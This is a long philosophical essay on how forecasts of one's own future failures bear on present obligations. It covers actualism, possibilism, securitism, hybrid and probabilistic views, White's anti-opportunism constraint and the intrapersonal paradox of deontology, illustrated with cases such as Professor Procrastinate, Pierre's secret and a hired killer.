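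Both sides accept that she can review the plan, since she can agree today and, once she has agreed, will be able to read it. They disagree about whether a course of action that she could follow, but wouldn't, affects what she ought to answer today. In the terms of the four-week budget, actualism uses the will test with an accurate forecast. Possibilism relies on what she can do, but it requires the first step of the best course, whereas the can test permits any first step that leaves success possible.

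The same structure appears in many everyday choices. PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes a man called Gifre, who would do best to eat one cookie and second best to eat none. But if he started, he would finish the bag and make himself sick. Possibilists say he ought to eat a cookie.

### Possibilism and the worst outcome

The main objection to possibilism is that patients will die if the professor does what it requires of her today, and that it would require the same thing however many patients there were. Its verdict does not depend on what she would do next week.

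Possibilists such as Patricia Greenspan and Michael Zimmerman reply that there are two kinds of obligation. An unconditional obligation is to take the best course of all, and a conditional obligation is to take the best course that meets a given condition. Unconditionally, the professor ought to agree and review the plan. But given that she won't review it, she ought to decline, because declining is better than agreeing and then not reviewing it.

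Possibilists have to reject the inference from "given that she won't review the plan, she ought to decline" and "she won't review it" to "she ought to decline." Otherwise they would end up with the actualist verdict. Vessel (2015), in *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought*, explains that the inference would be legitimate if the professor were unable to change whether she reviews the plan, but she can change it.

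There is also a more general reason to block this inference. "Given that she won't review the plan, she ought not to review it" is trivially true, because every option consistent with the condition is one where she doesn't review it. If she could drop a condition whenever it was true, she would have a duty not to review the plan. By the same reasoning, everyone would have a duty to do whatever they were going to do. Vessel cites Zimmerman's remark that acting morally would then be "ridiculously easy".

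So possibilism is consistent, and it doesn't treat agreeing and then doing nothing as just as good as declining. But the professor has to answer the student today. She has an unconditional obligation to agree and a conditional one to decline, and she meets the condition. Possibilists say that both obligations are real but don't say which she should act on. Cohen and Timmerman conclude in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism* that the reply makes possibilism easier to accept but leaves it in tension with the idea that people should act in ways that bring about the best outcome.

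### Good advice and wasted plane tickets

Suppose the professor asks a friend who knows her habits for advice. The friend should surely tell her to decline, which suggests that she ought to decline.

Possibilists such as Fred Feldman and Erik Carlson agree that the friend should give this advice but deny that it is true. She too ought to do the best she can, and sometimes that means giving false advice. Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, he ought to turn right, but nobody should tell him to.

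The comparison is imperfect because the child would defy the advice, whereas the professor wants a true answer and would follow it. Using conditional obligation, the friend can honestly say, "If you aren't going to review it, decline." But the professor may reply, "I'm not going to, so should I decline?" A possibilist friend then has to say no, lie, or avoid the question.

Christopher Woodard raised a similar problem in 2009 with a case that affects only the agent. A nervous flyer would do best to buy a plane ticket and board the plane. Doing neither would be second best, and buying the ticket but staying home would be worst. If she bought the ticket, she would stay home, so it seems foolish for her to buy it. If her forecast matters when only her own money is at stake, it would be strange for the professor's forecast not to matter when patients' lives are at stake.

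Possibilists can give the same reply here. The flyer ought to buy the ticket and board, but given that she won't board, she ought not to buy it. Zimmerman adds that possibilism treats prudence and morality alike, because both depend on what the agent can control. This removes the asymmetry, but it requires accepting that the flyer ought, unconditionally, to buy a ticket she won't use. The sophisticated buyer in the yoga example turned down the basic membership for this reason.

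Philosophers have mixed intuitions about such cases. A resolute flyer would board the plane, so her forecast would be different. The case is harder when the flyer could be resolute but won't be.

### How a vice becomes an exemption

According to actualism, the professor ought to decline, and if she does, the patients live. Suppose the student had instead asked a conscientious colleague with the same expertise. The colleague would review the plan if she agreed to, so actualism requires her to agree and do the work. Procrastinate could do the same work, but she has no duty to agree, simply because she wouldn't do it. Her vice therefore exempts her from the duty, and critics say this excuses her too easily.

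Actualists reply that ignoring the vice would be worse. Agreeing is part of the best course of action, but it is also part of the worst, which is the one she would follow. The reply is strong in the drug case, where declining protects the patients from her.

The case for adjusting what one ought to do to one's expected failure is weaker when the supposed precaution protects nobody. In *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People*, Timmerman and Swenson (2019) describe Gabi, who has $500 and wants a new tablet. If she keeps the money today, she will be able to save three lives with it tomorrow, but she would buy the tablet instead. Nothing she can do today would ensure that she keeps the money and saves them. Knowing all this, she buys the tablet today so that she won't do anything wrong tomorrow.

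According to actualism, it would be wrong for Gabi to buy the tablet tomorrow but permissible to buy it today, even though she ends up with the same tablet and the same three people die either way. The professor's forecast is a reason to let someone more reliable check the plan, whereas Gabi's forecast only lets her avoid a choice she would get wrong.

Timmerman and Swenson focus mainly on blame. Most people would accept that someone who does a permissible thing for the right reasons, and for no wrong ones, isn't to blame for it. If actualism is true, Gabi seems to meet this standard, but only because she would do something blameworthy tomorrow. Timmerman and Swenson think actualists can solve this problem. One idea they consider is that people can be to blame for a present act because of earlier bad choices.

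They also argue that possibilism has an off-the-hook problem of its own, which the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates with Apathetic Andy. Andy could play video games tonight and give his spare income to charity tomorrow. He could also read the philosopher Peter Singer tonight and give the money tomorrow, which would be equally good overall. But he would give the money only if he had read Singer first. Possibilism permits him to play games because doing so is part of one of the two best courses of action open to him. He plays, and the next day he spends the money on more games.

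Andy's case is the hopeful kind of self-licensing, except that he doesn't need a false forecast. Under possibilism, being able to give the money tomorrow is enough to permit tonight's games. Gabi's is the gloomy kind, in which expecting to fail removes a duty. Each view therefore rules out one kind of self-licensing but allows the other.

### Two duties that nobody could fulfil together

Actualism also has a technical problem. Its definition doesn't limit how long an "act" may be, so an actualist can treat "agree and review" as a single option. If the professor took this option, the result would be 10, the best she could achieve. So she ought to agree and review. But the actualist has already concluded that she ought to decline, and she can't do both.

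In 1976, Goldman proposed judging acts in order. The professor first picks the immediate answer that would lead to the best result, and only then considers the next step. Declining would lead to the better result, so she never has to consider whether to review the plan. In Goldman's own example, Jones could go to the office and cast a useful vote at a faculty meeting. But if she went, she would meet a student there and discourage him from seeking psychiatric help. She therefore ought to stay at home, and then spend the day there as well as she can.

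Jordan Howard Sobel reached a similar result by comparing whole lives, but only those the agent can secure by what she does now. The professor would not review the plan whatever answer she gave today, so Sobel leaves out every life in which she reviews it. Goldman and Sobel both avoid the clash, but the professor is still exempt on either view.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) argued that the professor has both obligations, because what someone ought to do depends on which set of options one is considering. She ought to decline if the options are today's two answers, and she ought to agree and review if they are complete courses of action. She can still avoid doing wrong by agreeing and reviewing. If she did, agreeing would not lead to disaster, and she would have had no duty to decline. Jackson and Pargetter can also say that her vice doesn't excuse her, since she still has the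 duty to agree and review.

But they have to deny the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. On their view, the professor ought to agree and review, yet it isn't true that she ought to agree. Most logicians of obligation have wanted to keep the principle. In 1968 Hector-Neri Castañeda used it to argue that utilitarianism contradicts itself, and the replies to him grew into the present debate.

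It also matters a lot who lists the options. Suppose a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, ranked from best to worst, and that he would kill someone if he didn't gamble. If the list has only gambling and not gambling, he ought to gamble, even though he could go to work. Jackson and Pargetter can point out that he ought to go to work when the list has all three options. But someone who wants permission to gamble could consider only the shorter list.

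### Securitism: would it help to resolve now?

Goldman changed her view in 1978 because of another problem, in which Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. Jones's best option is to neither change lanes nor accelerate. If she is going to change lanes, it is better to accelerate as well. But if she accelerates without changing lanes, she will hit the truck.

In fact, she is about to change lanes without accelerating. Given that she is going to change lanes, it seems that she ought to accelerate. Given that she isn't going to accelerate, it seems that she ought not to change lanes. If she followed both pieces of advice, she would hit the truck. Goldman concluded that an agent must not treat what she is freely doing at the moment of choice as a fixed fact. (Whether she can even predict a choice while making it is a separate question.)

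Cohen and Timmerman (2016), in *Actualism Has Control Issues*, extend this point to later acts. Actualists wouldn't let the professor excuse a bad answer today by predicting that she will give it, since she could answer differently. But they do let her excuse it by predicting what she will do next week. Cohen and Timmerman see no moral reason to treat the two predictions differently if she has the same control today over both acts.

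Douglas Portmore's securitism, set out in 2011, meets this objection. A course of action is securable if the agent could form an intention now that would lead her to carry it out. On this view, she ought to do whatever is part of the best securable course. So a forecast of failure counts only if no intention she could form now would prevent the failure.

This separates two professors whom simple actualism treats alike:

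- One would agree only as a false promise, with no intention of reviewing the plan. But if she resolved today to agree and review it, she would. Under securitism she ought to agree, although it is true that if she agreed, she wouldn't review it.
- The other would put the work off next week whatever she resolved today. She ought to decline.

Portmore also requires that the agent could have the intention without holding attitudes she ought not to have. Suppose that at two o'clock a man could ensure that he eats a healthy dinner only by irrationally believing that his life depended on it. Then he has no obligation at two o'clock to eat that dinner.

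Securitism rules out many convenient excuses in a rule check. The professor can't excuse herself just by saying "I would only let him down", because she must also ask what would happen if she seriously resolved not to. But that question is hard to answer honestly. A professor as unaware of her present bias as Augenblick and Rabin's students were would overestimate how well her resolutions would hold and agree to check the drug plan.

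Securitism still exempts the second professor, and Vessel objects that it therefore makes morality far more demanding for virtuous people than for vicious ones. Securitists can answer that a later choice the professor can't influence today is like another person's choice. If a colleague were certain not to read the plan, nobody would think she ought to send it to that colleague. But next week's choice will be hers, and she will be to blame for it, as White argued about self-prediction in general.

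Another difficulty for securitism is that its verdict can change even though the agent has done nothing wrong. Cohen and Timmerman illustrate this in their chapter on consequentialism with Alice, whose ex-partner has invited her to a wedding. The table lists her options.

| Course | Value |
|---|---|
| Go to the wedding and stay sober | 20 |
| Stay at home and do research | 15 |
| Stay at home and play video games | 5 |
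| Go to the wedding and get drunk | −20 |

If Alice went to the wedding she would get drunk, and if she stayed at home she would play games, whatever she resolves today. The best course she can secure today is therefore to stay at home and play games, so securitism now implies that she ought to play games later. But once she is at home, she can do research just by deciding to, and securitism then implies that she ought to do research. What she ought to do has changed, even though she has met every earlier requirement.

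Jacob Ross called this the nonratifiability problem and designed a version of securitism to avoid it, but Cohen and Timmerman argue that his version fails too. They think the problem is serious because, if Alice were fully rational and foresaw the reversal, she couldn't decide today to play games, so securitism would seem to require something impossible. In practice the reversal may do little harm, because Alice gets the better instruction in time to follow it, but it means that today's verdict about a later act can't serve as a plan.

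### Two senses of "ought"

Many people feel that the professor ought to agree, since she could do the work, and also that she ought to decline, since she won't. In 1979 Michael McKinsey proposed that she has both obligations, at different levels. Her primary obligation is to agree and review the plan. Because she won't fulfil it, she has a secondary obligation to decline.

Timmerman and Cohen, in *Moral Obligations*, develop this idea into two "hybrid" theories. Under one, single obligation hybridism, the professor's moral obligation is the possibilist one, so she morally ought to agree and review. How she practically ought to act today is a separate matter. If she can secure the best course by forming an intention now, she practically ought to do what morality requires. Otherwise, she generally ought, in the practical sense, to take the least bad course she can secure. If her resolutions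 would fail, she should therefore decline, while accepting that declining is morally wrong.

This division answers both main objections. Her vice doesn't cancel her obligation, and nobody dies because she follows the advice. Gabi, too, is still obligated to save the three lives and can be to blame if she doesn't. Timmerman (2019) recommends the same division to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can. Which acts are right depends on the best series of acts over a lifetime, but the person makes each decision in light of what they would actually do later.

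In dual obligations hybridism, both "oughts" are moral obligations. The first depends on the professor's actual character, and the second on the character she would have had if she had always met obligations of the first kind. If a lifetime of keeping her word would have made her someone who could be sure of reviewing the plan, she has an obligation of the second kind to agree and review it.

The two theories disagree about a person who comes into existence with an adult mind and a procrastinator's character. She has no past failures, so under the dual theory her only obligation is to decline. Under the single theory she is obliged to agree and review, like everyone else who could do the work.

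The main difficulty with hybridism is that a conscientious professor must sometimes knowingly do wrong because the wrong act is what she practically ought to do. Hybridism is also close to what possibilists already said using conditional obligations. It adds that, of the two verdicts, she should act on the actualist one.

### When there is only a chance that she will fail

All these views treat what the professor would do as settled. *Probabilism* (2023) argues that this is incompatible with her being free. If she is free, whether she reviews the plan must stay open until she does or doesn't, so there is only a probability, somewhere between 0 and 1, that she would review it.

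The rule that follows is to choose the immediate act with the highest expected value. If p is the probability that she would review the plan after agreeing, B the value of the best outcome, D the value of declining and W the value of the worst outcome, she ought to agree when

pB + (1 − p)W > D, or p > (D − W) / (B − W).

*Probabilism* illustrates this with a doctor who must decide whether to give the first of two injections. The first harms the patient unless the second follows, and there is a 10% chance that she would give the second. The same numbers work for the professor's case. In the last row of the table, no colleague is available, so the patients will almost certainly die if she declines.

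| Version | B | D | W | Value of agreeing if p = 10% | Verdict | She ought to agree if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job talk | 10 | 0 | −10 | −8 | decline | 50% |
| Drug plan | 10 | 0 | −10,000 | −8,999 | decline | 99.9% |
| Drug plan, no colleague | 10 | −9,999 | −10,000 | −8,999 | agree | 0.01% |

The last two rows are the main evidence for probabilism. Agreeing looks reckless when a colleague can check the plan, but when nobody else can, even a small chance that she will do the work seems worth taking. Possibilism requires her to agree in both versions, and actualism, which assumes she would definitely fail, requires her to decline in both. *Probabilism* cites Daniel Immerman, who argued in 2020 that how far people should accommodate their future misbehaviour depends on how bad it will be.

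The argument about freedom is much more controversial than the arithmetic. It requires that determinism is false and that the future doesn't yet exist, and many philosophers think that people can be free even if everything they do is determined. Someone who rejects the argument could still do the same arithmetic using the professor's evidence about herself. The result would then be what she ought to do given her evidence, rather than given all the facts.

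Probabilism also doesn't fully escape the off-the-hook objection. *Probabilism* replies that nobody is obligated to do what they cannot do. That works for a professor who is unable to review the paper, but a professor with a 10% chance of reviewing it is able to. In the job-talk version, her unreliability still exempts her from a duty to agree, while a colleague with a 60% chance has that duty.

### Which forecasts count in a rule check

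The table shows which forecasts each view allows and what each view implies for two professors asked to check the drug plan when a colleague is available. Both would agree and then do nothing. One would review the plan if she firmly resolved today to do so, but the other would fail to review it whatever she resolved.

| View | Forecasts it admits | A resolution would work | No resolution would work |
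|---|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | none, except to find conditional obligations | agree | agree |
| Actualism (Goldman 1976) | what she would do after each answer she can give today | decline | decline |
| Jackson and Pargetter | the same for today's answers, but none that rules out a complete course she could follow | decline, but also agree-and-review | decline, but also agree-and-review |
| Securitism | only failures that no present intention would prevent | agree | decline |
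| Single obligation hybridism | none for what is right; the same as securitism for what to do now | agree | decline, though it is wrong |
| Probabilism | the chance of each later act, never a certainty | agree only if the chance is above 99.9% | agree only if the chance is above 99.9% |

The verdicts change if the professor can do more than say yes or no. Suppose she could agree and, in the same message, ask the colleague to check the plan on Friday if her review hasn't arrived by then. If that arrangement is reliable, nobody would die if she failed to do the review, and agreeing would turn out about as well as declining. Probabilism would then favour agreeing if there were any real chance that she would do the work. The spender who hands 240 to a friend does much the same thing. If the professor can make her failure harmless in advance, she doesn't need to settle whether her forecast excuses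 her.

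## The friend who expects to betray a secret: when a forecast becomes an excuse

The professor would protect the patients from her own unreliability by declining to check the drug plan, while Gabi protects nobody by buying her tablet a day early. Yet both expect to do wrong later and settle for less than the best because of it. White looked for a way to tell such cases apart in his 2021 *Noûs* paper on self-prediction.

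In one of his examples, a daughter knows it would be nice to call her mother on Mother's Day, provided she is kind. But their calls usually go badly, and she would probably say something cruel when her mother asked again about her love life, so she sends an email instead. In another, a friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one eventually, so he tells it now, to people who will laugh.

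The daughter could be kind throughout the call, and Pierre could keep quiet for good. Both know this, and both choose the second-best course because they expect that aiming for the best would end in the worst, yet only Pierre seems to be making an excuse.

### What expected value recommends

One answer is that neither has done anything wrong. On a view that White attributes to Frank Jackson, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value, the same rule that applied to the professor under probabilism. The table lists the three options in each case, with invented numbers for how good or bad each one is.

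| Case | A (best) | B (second-best) | C (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's Day | call and be kind (10) | send an email (4) | call and be cruel (−20) |
| Pierre | keep the secret (0) | tell it now for a laugh (−8) | tell it later for nothing (−10) |

If p is the probability that the daughter would be kind, calling is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), which is more than 4 only when p is above 80%. For Pierre, let p be the probability that he would keep the secret for good. Staying quiet now is worth −10(1 − p), which is better than the −8 for telling now only when p is above 20%. If he puts p at 10%, telling now has the higher expected value.

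White accepts the result for the daughter but not for Pierre, who seems to be rationalising a betrayal. Selfishness doesn't explain the difference, because Pierre would still be wrong even if he told the secret to cheer up someone who had done something equally embarrassing. The man who eats pizza because his diet will fail anyway seems to be making the same kind of excuse, though he harms only himself.

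### The anti-opportunism constraint

White proposes a limit on which reasons may count once an agent expects to fail. It works in three steps:

1. List the reasons for choosing the second-best course (B) over the worst (C).
2. Cross out every reason that also favours B over the best course (A). White calls these reasons "ideally defeated", because someone who could rely on herself would choose A in spite of them.
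3. Choose B only if the remaining reasons are enough to justify it over starting on A and risking C.

The daughter's main reason for sending an email is to avoid hurting her mother. This reason counts because it favours an email over a cruel call but not over a kind one. Suppose the email also spares her an awkward half-hour, which accounts for 1 of its 4 points. This reason doesn't count, because she would be spared the half-hour whether the call was kind or cruel, so the email is now worth 3 points. She should now call if her chance of being kind is above about 77%, rather than 80%. At 30%, she should still send the email.

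Pierre's −8 combines −10 for the betrayal and 2 for the laugh. The laugh is his only reason to tell the secret now rather than later, and it favours telling now over never telling just as much. Without the laugh, telling now is worth −10, and he does better to stay quiet if there is any chance that he will keep the secret. Even if he were certain to tell it eventually, he would have no good reason to tell it today.

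The dieter may be right that one salad won't help his cholesterol if he is going to give up next week. But his only reason to eat pizza today is that he would enjoy it, and he would also enjoy it more than keeping to a successful diet, so his enjoyment can't justify the pizza. The same applies to the coat that the spender bought once she expected to exceed her cap of 400.

Now suppose Pierre fears that unless he tells the secret today, he will blurt it out later where it would do his friend's reputation much more harm. Protecting that reputation is a reason to tell the secret now rather than later, but not a reason to tell it now rather than keep it. This reason survives the second step, and White thinks it could justify telling. If today's listeners also laugh, that doesn't make Pierre's act any worse, but the laugh can't be what justifies telling.

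The constraint is meant to stop people from benefiting from their own faults. A loyal friend has to give up the laugh, so if Pierre could have it because he is disloyal, his disloyalty would be, in White's words, "a kind of boon". Critics of actualism complained that under it a vice could exempt the professor from a duty. White lets her use the forecast to protect the patients, but not count the free evening she would gain as a reason to decline.

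### One value, or many

White admits that the constraint excludes nothing if only one value exists. Suppose only total happiness matters. The laugh is then just part of the total, which is higher if Pierre tells the secret now than if he tells it later, and higher still if he never tells it. Total happiness never favours the second-best course over the best, so the constraint has nothing to exclude. A utilitarian who holds this view could accept the constraint and still let Pierre tell. White finds this view of value seriously implausible.

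People who recognise many values face a related difficulty, because they can describe their reasons in more than one way. Pierre might say that he wants to avoid a pointless betrayal. Keeping the secret avoids that, but so does telling it now, since he gets a laugh out of it. Under this description, his reason survives the second step. White answers that the main thing wrong with a pointless betrayal is the betrayal, which telling now doesn't avoid. That seems right, but Pierre must then judge honestly what is wrong with the worst course before he can apply the test.

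### The smoker who keeps her cigarettes

The constraint also misses a case that looks like an excuse. Patty is trying to quit smoking and knows from experience that she may well start again. She keeps a nearly full pack to save about $10 if she relapses. Wanting to save money doesn't conflict with quitting, so she isn't using her expected failure to get something a stronger-willed person would have to give up. Still, she doesn't seem to be taking her attempt to quit seriously.

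White calls throwing the pack away an agency-supporting act, meaning one that makes the agent more likely to do what she has set out to do. It removes a cigarette that would be within reach during a craving. Other examples include setting up an incentive, asking friends for support and learning to direct one's attention. Many of these acts have a downside only if the agent fails. Patty, for example, would have to buy another pack. White suggests that she should perhaps ignore this kind of downside, or at least give it less weight than usual. But she may sensibly put a crystal ashtray into storage instead of throwing it out, because owning one hardly affects whether she smokes.

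But White isn't sure that a separate rule is necessary, since expected value may already explain Patty's mistake. Suppose that throwing the pack away raises her chance of quitting from 20% to 21%. She then has a 79% chance of relapsing and having to spend $10, for an expected cost of $7.90. The extra percentage point is worth more than that if she values quitting at more than $790, which she surely does.

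The proposed rule could also do harm. Anett John studied a savings product with a penalty, an agency-supporting device that cost savers money only if they failed. More than half of those who signed up lost money. Telling savers to give the penalty less weight would have encouraged more of them to sign up. Patty can ignore the price of a pack because it is small, but that doesn't show that people should ignore such costs in general.

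### Is it evasive to predict one's own choices at all?

Some philosophers would object earlier in Pierre's reasoning, when he first treats his future betrayal as something to predict. They draw on Jean-Paul Sartre's idea of bad faith, a kind of self-deception in which people deny their own freedom. In *Prediction and Decision*, Pamela Hieronymi (2026) finds two forms of it in Sartre. In one, a person pretends that a prediction settles what he will do, as if he had no part in it. In the other, a gambler who has resolved to quit treats the resolution as if it settled the future, and forgets that he will have to keep renewing it. The friend who says he will probably gamble away his windfall comes close to the first form. Pierre fits neither, because he knows he is choosing to tell.

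Marušić's charge of epistemic evasion is broader. He thinks we can rationally believe we will do something that is up to us and worth doing, even when the evidence suggests we may well fail. He told Marshall, in *evidence agency and bad faith*, that a lover who says "I promise to try to be faithful to you" promises too little. Only ceasing to try could prevent the lover from being faithful, so the weaker promise presents a choice as a matter of luck.

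*Agency and Evidence* (Marušić and Schwenkler) illustrates the view with a woman who wants to run a marathon that assigns places by lottery. She has an 80% chance of getting a place and, if she gets one, an 80% chance of running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. But she can only wait for the lottery result, whereas she can decide to run. An injured ankle on the day would give her a reason not to run, while wanting to stay in bed would not. If she put both chances into an expected-value calculation, she would believe both that she will run and that there is a 20% chance she won't.

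Marušić and Schwenkler still think she should treat her record as a measure of how difficult the race will be. This may lead her to train harder, join a group or decide that the project isn't worth the effort. Marušić also thinks it is reasonable for a gambler to stay out of casinos because he would be likely to gamble there.

*Deliberative Openness and the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute*, a 2015 blog post, takes the opposite view. It recommends treating a later choice as fixed whenever nothing one decides now would affect it, and calls doing otherwise "magical thinking". But it also calls such cases very strange, because people who really want to do something later can usually form an intention and carry it out. So, as under securitism, Pierre may rely on his forecast only if resolving to keep the secret would make no difference.

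White agrees with Marušić that people shouldn't treat their reasons as weak just because they are likely to fail, but denies that using a forecast leads them to do so. He imagines Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. If Green went in, he would probably turn round and leave without a word. Green may still have good reason to go in, because confessing matters so much and he would lose so little by trying and failing.

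Hieronymi argues more directly against a ban on self-prediction. A woman may decide to testify in court partly because she is certain that she will tell the truth. She is relying on a forecast of her own later choice, and nobody would accuse her of evading anything. If her forecast can be a good reason, a forecast of weakness can't be a bad one simply because it is a forecast. Hieronymi thinks the problem is that the agent expects to act differently from how she thinks she should.

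The daughter is also a hard case for Marušić. He could compare her to the gambler and say that she carries out her decision not to hurt her mother by sending an email. But she needs the email only because she expects to be cruel. Once Marušić allows a forecast to justify such precautions, he and White disagree mainly about how people should think of what they do, and much less about what they may do.

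### A marathon, a recital and a $20 bet

*Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, by Schwenkler and Bierson, contains the most detailed criticism of the constraint. In their example, a billionaire offers to make a huge gift to charity if a parent trains for a marathon in six months and finishes it. But registering means standing in line during a child's piano recital, and the parent will probably not do the training.

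Suppose the gift is worth 100, the recital is worth 20 and the chance of finishing is 10%. Registering is then worth 10, so the parent should go to the recital. But the recital also favours declining over registering and finishing the race, so it can't count under the constraint. With nothing else in favour of declining, the parent should register even if the chance of finishing is 1%. Schwenkler and Bierson find it incredible that the recital couldn't count at all, and it is hard to disagree, since going to the recital doesn't seem like taking advantage of a fault.

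Their other main example is almost the same as Pierre's case. Leanne's friend tells her a funny, harmless secret and bets her $20 that she can't keep it until the end of the night. Later she has a chance to tell it in a way that would make her a little more popular, which she values at $5. If she has only a 10% chance of lasting the night, keeping quiet has an expected value of $2, so she might as well tell. The constraint rules out telling for the same reason it rules out Pierre's laugh, yet Leanne seems sensible.

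In a third case, someone offered a job as a firefighter is more cowardly and slightly less fit than the next candidate. Because of the difference in fitness, declining the job would be slightly better for public safety than taking it and being brave. Schwenkler and Bierson conclude that White must ignore public safety altogether, including the much larger danger from cowardice. This objection is weaker, because White could separate the danger due to cowardice, which doesn't arise if the firefighter is brave, from the danger due to poor fitness. But the more freely people may divide up their reasons, the easier it is for Pierre to find a description that suits him.

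### A duty to a friend and a reason to win a bet

Schwenkler and Bierson explain the difference between Pierre and Leanne with a distinction from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. If moving a box would make a shelf fall, that is a bad result to weigh against the benefits of moving it. A chess rule is a different kind of consideration. A player who has already moved her king can't castle, however much it would help her, because the rules forbid it. Anscombe called considerations of this second kind *logoi*, and counted promises, rights and rules among them. They need not be absolute. Someone may break a promise to save a life, but not to do something more enjoyable.

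Expecting to fail weakens some reasons for acting but not others. Leanne has less reason to keep quiet if she probably won't win the $20. Pierre's duty to his friend is no weaker because he expects to break it, and getting a laugh couldn't justify breaking it. Similarly, someone counting calories may eat a small snack now to avoid a worse one from the vending machine later, but someone keeping a religious fast may not. Schwenkler and Bierson also see no reason to treat one's own weakness differently from anyone else's. An employer would consider whether an applicant was likely to lose courage in a fire, and the applicant should too.

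The dieter with the pizza is a harder case for Schwenkler and Bierson. They agree with White that he is not managing his faults responsibly. But he is dieting to lower his cholesterol, which is a result to weigh, and if his forecast is right, he has weighed it correctly. They can rule out the pizza if he has made the diet a rule for himself, like the personal rules Ainslie describes. But they say such a rule binds him only while he remains committed to it, and he may lose that commitment when he sees the pizza.

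Hieronymi agrees with White about both versions of Pierre but explains them differently. She thinks people planning for the next-best outcome should still be guided by the reasons they would want to act on if they could rely on themselves. Pierre breaks this rule because he tells the secret now for the same kind of reason that would lead him to tell it later, a reason he already considers poor. Her explanation seems to handle the recital case better, since the parent would skip training out of laziness, not out of love for piano music. It doesn't obviously help Leanne, who would also consider a little popularity a poor reason to lose $20.

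White died in early 2021 (Hieronymi, *Introduction to “Action and Production”*, 2022), so he can't answer these objections. His constraint gives convincing results for the daughter, both versions of Pierre and the dieter, and it explains why damage control differs from taking advantage. But the recital and the bet show that it is too strong as a general rule. It works best where a duty or a resolution already rules out acting for the reason in question. An agent who is only weighing one good against another can reasonably settle for the one she is more likely to get.

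Even in its narrower form, the constraint tests Pierre's reasons but takes his forecast as given. If he wants to tell the secret for a laugh, he only has to convince himself that he would otherwise tell it somewhere worse. Hieronymi's *Decision and Prediction* (2026) provides a partial safeguard, which is to look first for a way to make the best course possible after all. For example, a parent who can't bear to let a child cry at night can leave the house and put their partner in charge. Pierre could stay away from the people he most wants to impress. If he hasn't tried that, he can hardly claim that telling the secret today is his least harmful option.

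## Breaking a rule once to keep oneself from breaking it five times

Pierre would betray his friend for a laugh, which is a poor reason to break a rule. Someone else might break a rule today so that she breaks it less often later, using a forecast of her own future wrongs to justify a wrong now.

Most people think it wrong to kill an innocent person even to stop someone else from killing five. Philosophers call a ban of this kind a deontic constraint, and call moral theories that contain them deontological. Constraints are puzzling because anyone who thinks killing is terrible should presumably want as little of it as possible. *The Paradox of Deontology* (Bruns, 2021) gives the example of someone who could murder a rich uncle and give the money to charity. This seems wrong even if another person will otherwise murder two uncles, each half as rich, for the same cause.

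A common defense of the rule against murder is that each person is responsible first of all for her own acts, so she must not murder, whatever anyone else does. But Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, points out that this gives no guidance to someone who could kill one person to prevent herself from killing five, because she would be the killer either way. If her task is to minimize her own killings, she should apparently kill the one.

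### A murder that a forecast permits

Suppose a hired killer has five killings scheduled for next week. If he shot his employer's innocent bookkeeper today, the business would collapse and the jobs would fall through. Let q be the probability that he would go through with each job. He would then commit 5q killings on average if he spared the bookkeeper, and one if he shot him. Under the rule "minimise your own killings", the killer ought to shoot whenever q is above 20%.

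This is the gloomy kind of self-licensing, and it favours the worst people most. A man who was sure to refuse the jobs would have no such excuse, while a man with fifty jobs ahead of him would need a q of only 2%. Once the bookkeeper is dead, nobody can test the killer's forecast by seeing whether he loses his nerve. If new jobs came in every month and one murder always cancelled that month's jobs, a rule to murder as few people as possible would let him murder twelve a year.

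### Promises that cannot all be kept

The rule is nevertheless attractive in other cases. Hammerton (2020), in *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, shows that a ban on breaking promises could mean several things, including:

- Don't break promises.
- Break as few promises as you can over time.
- At each moment, break as few promises as you can at that moment.

All three rules forbid Sylvia to break a promise so that two strangers can keep theirs. They differ when all the promises are hers. Suppose she has promised to do something for César today and for Asha and Beth next week, but an unforeseen problem means she can keep either her promise to César or the other two. Under the first rule, she does wrong either way. Under the second, she should break her promise to César, and under the third, she should keep it and break the other two next week.

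Letting César down seems right. In *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, Portmore discusses a similar case from Lopez and colleagues (2009). A man has promised to help three neighbours move house but can help either the first or the other two. Intuitively, he should break one promise to keep two. Yet it seems wrong for him to break a promise so that another man can keep two. Portmore concludes that people have a special responsibility for their own promises, and that they may break one now to avoid breaking five comparable ones later.

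But Sylvia cannot keep all three promises, however firmly she resolves to, and she can see that without forecasting her own choices. The killer does need a forecast, because he could spare the bookkeeper today and also refuse the jobs next week. Portmore thinks that someone in the killer's position should refrain today, because refraining is part of the best course open to him, which is to kill nobody. A possibilist would reason the same way about Professor Procrastinate.

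Portmore doesn't treat the ban on murder as absolute. Portmore thinks one ought to commit a murder now if it were the only way to prevent hundreds of murders by others, or dozens by oneself. So a forecast can justify a murder, but only if it predicts a very bad outcome that no later resolve could prevent.

### Judging only the present act

Johnson rejects the view that people may violate constraints to minimise their own violations. On her account, constraints are relative to the time as well as to the agent. The killer's constraint today is not to kill today, and next week the same constraint will forbid the other five killings. His forecast of those killings therefore cannot affect whether he may kill today, just as someone with a weekly spending cap of 100 doesn't need to predict what she will spend next month.

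The remaining case is a person who cannot avoid a violation right now. Suppose Sylvia's three promises all fall due at the same moment. According to Hammerton, Johnson would say that both options are wrong but that Sylvia ought to choose the one that breaks fewer promises, because the balance of moral reasons favours it. Johnson admits that separating what is right from what one ought to do is counterintuitive.

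Hammerton also objects to rules that cover only present breaches. If Sylvia could do something today to stop herself from breaking a promise tomorrow, and nothing else were at stake, she would clearly be wrong not to do it. A rule that covers only today's breaches can't explain why without a second rule about the future.

An example from Hammerton (2017), in *Is Agent-Neutral Deontology Possible?*, shows how the second rule might work. A weak-willed woman shares a car with Ethel, and both want a man called Joe dead. The example allows her only two places to leave the car keys tonight. In one, she will find them first tomorrow, drive to Joe and kill him. In the other, Ethel will find them first and do the same. Hammerton argues that a deontologist must tell her to leave the keys for Ethel, because her first responsibility is to make sure that she doesn't kill. This verdict is uncomfortable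 because Joe dies either way, but the forecast only gives her a duty to take a precaution. It doesn't permit her to kill.

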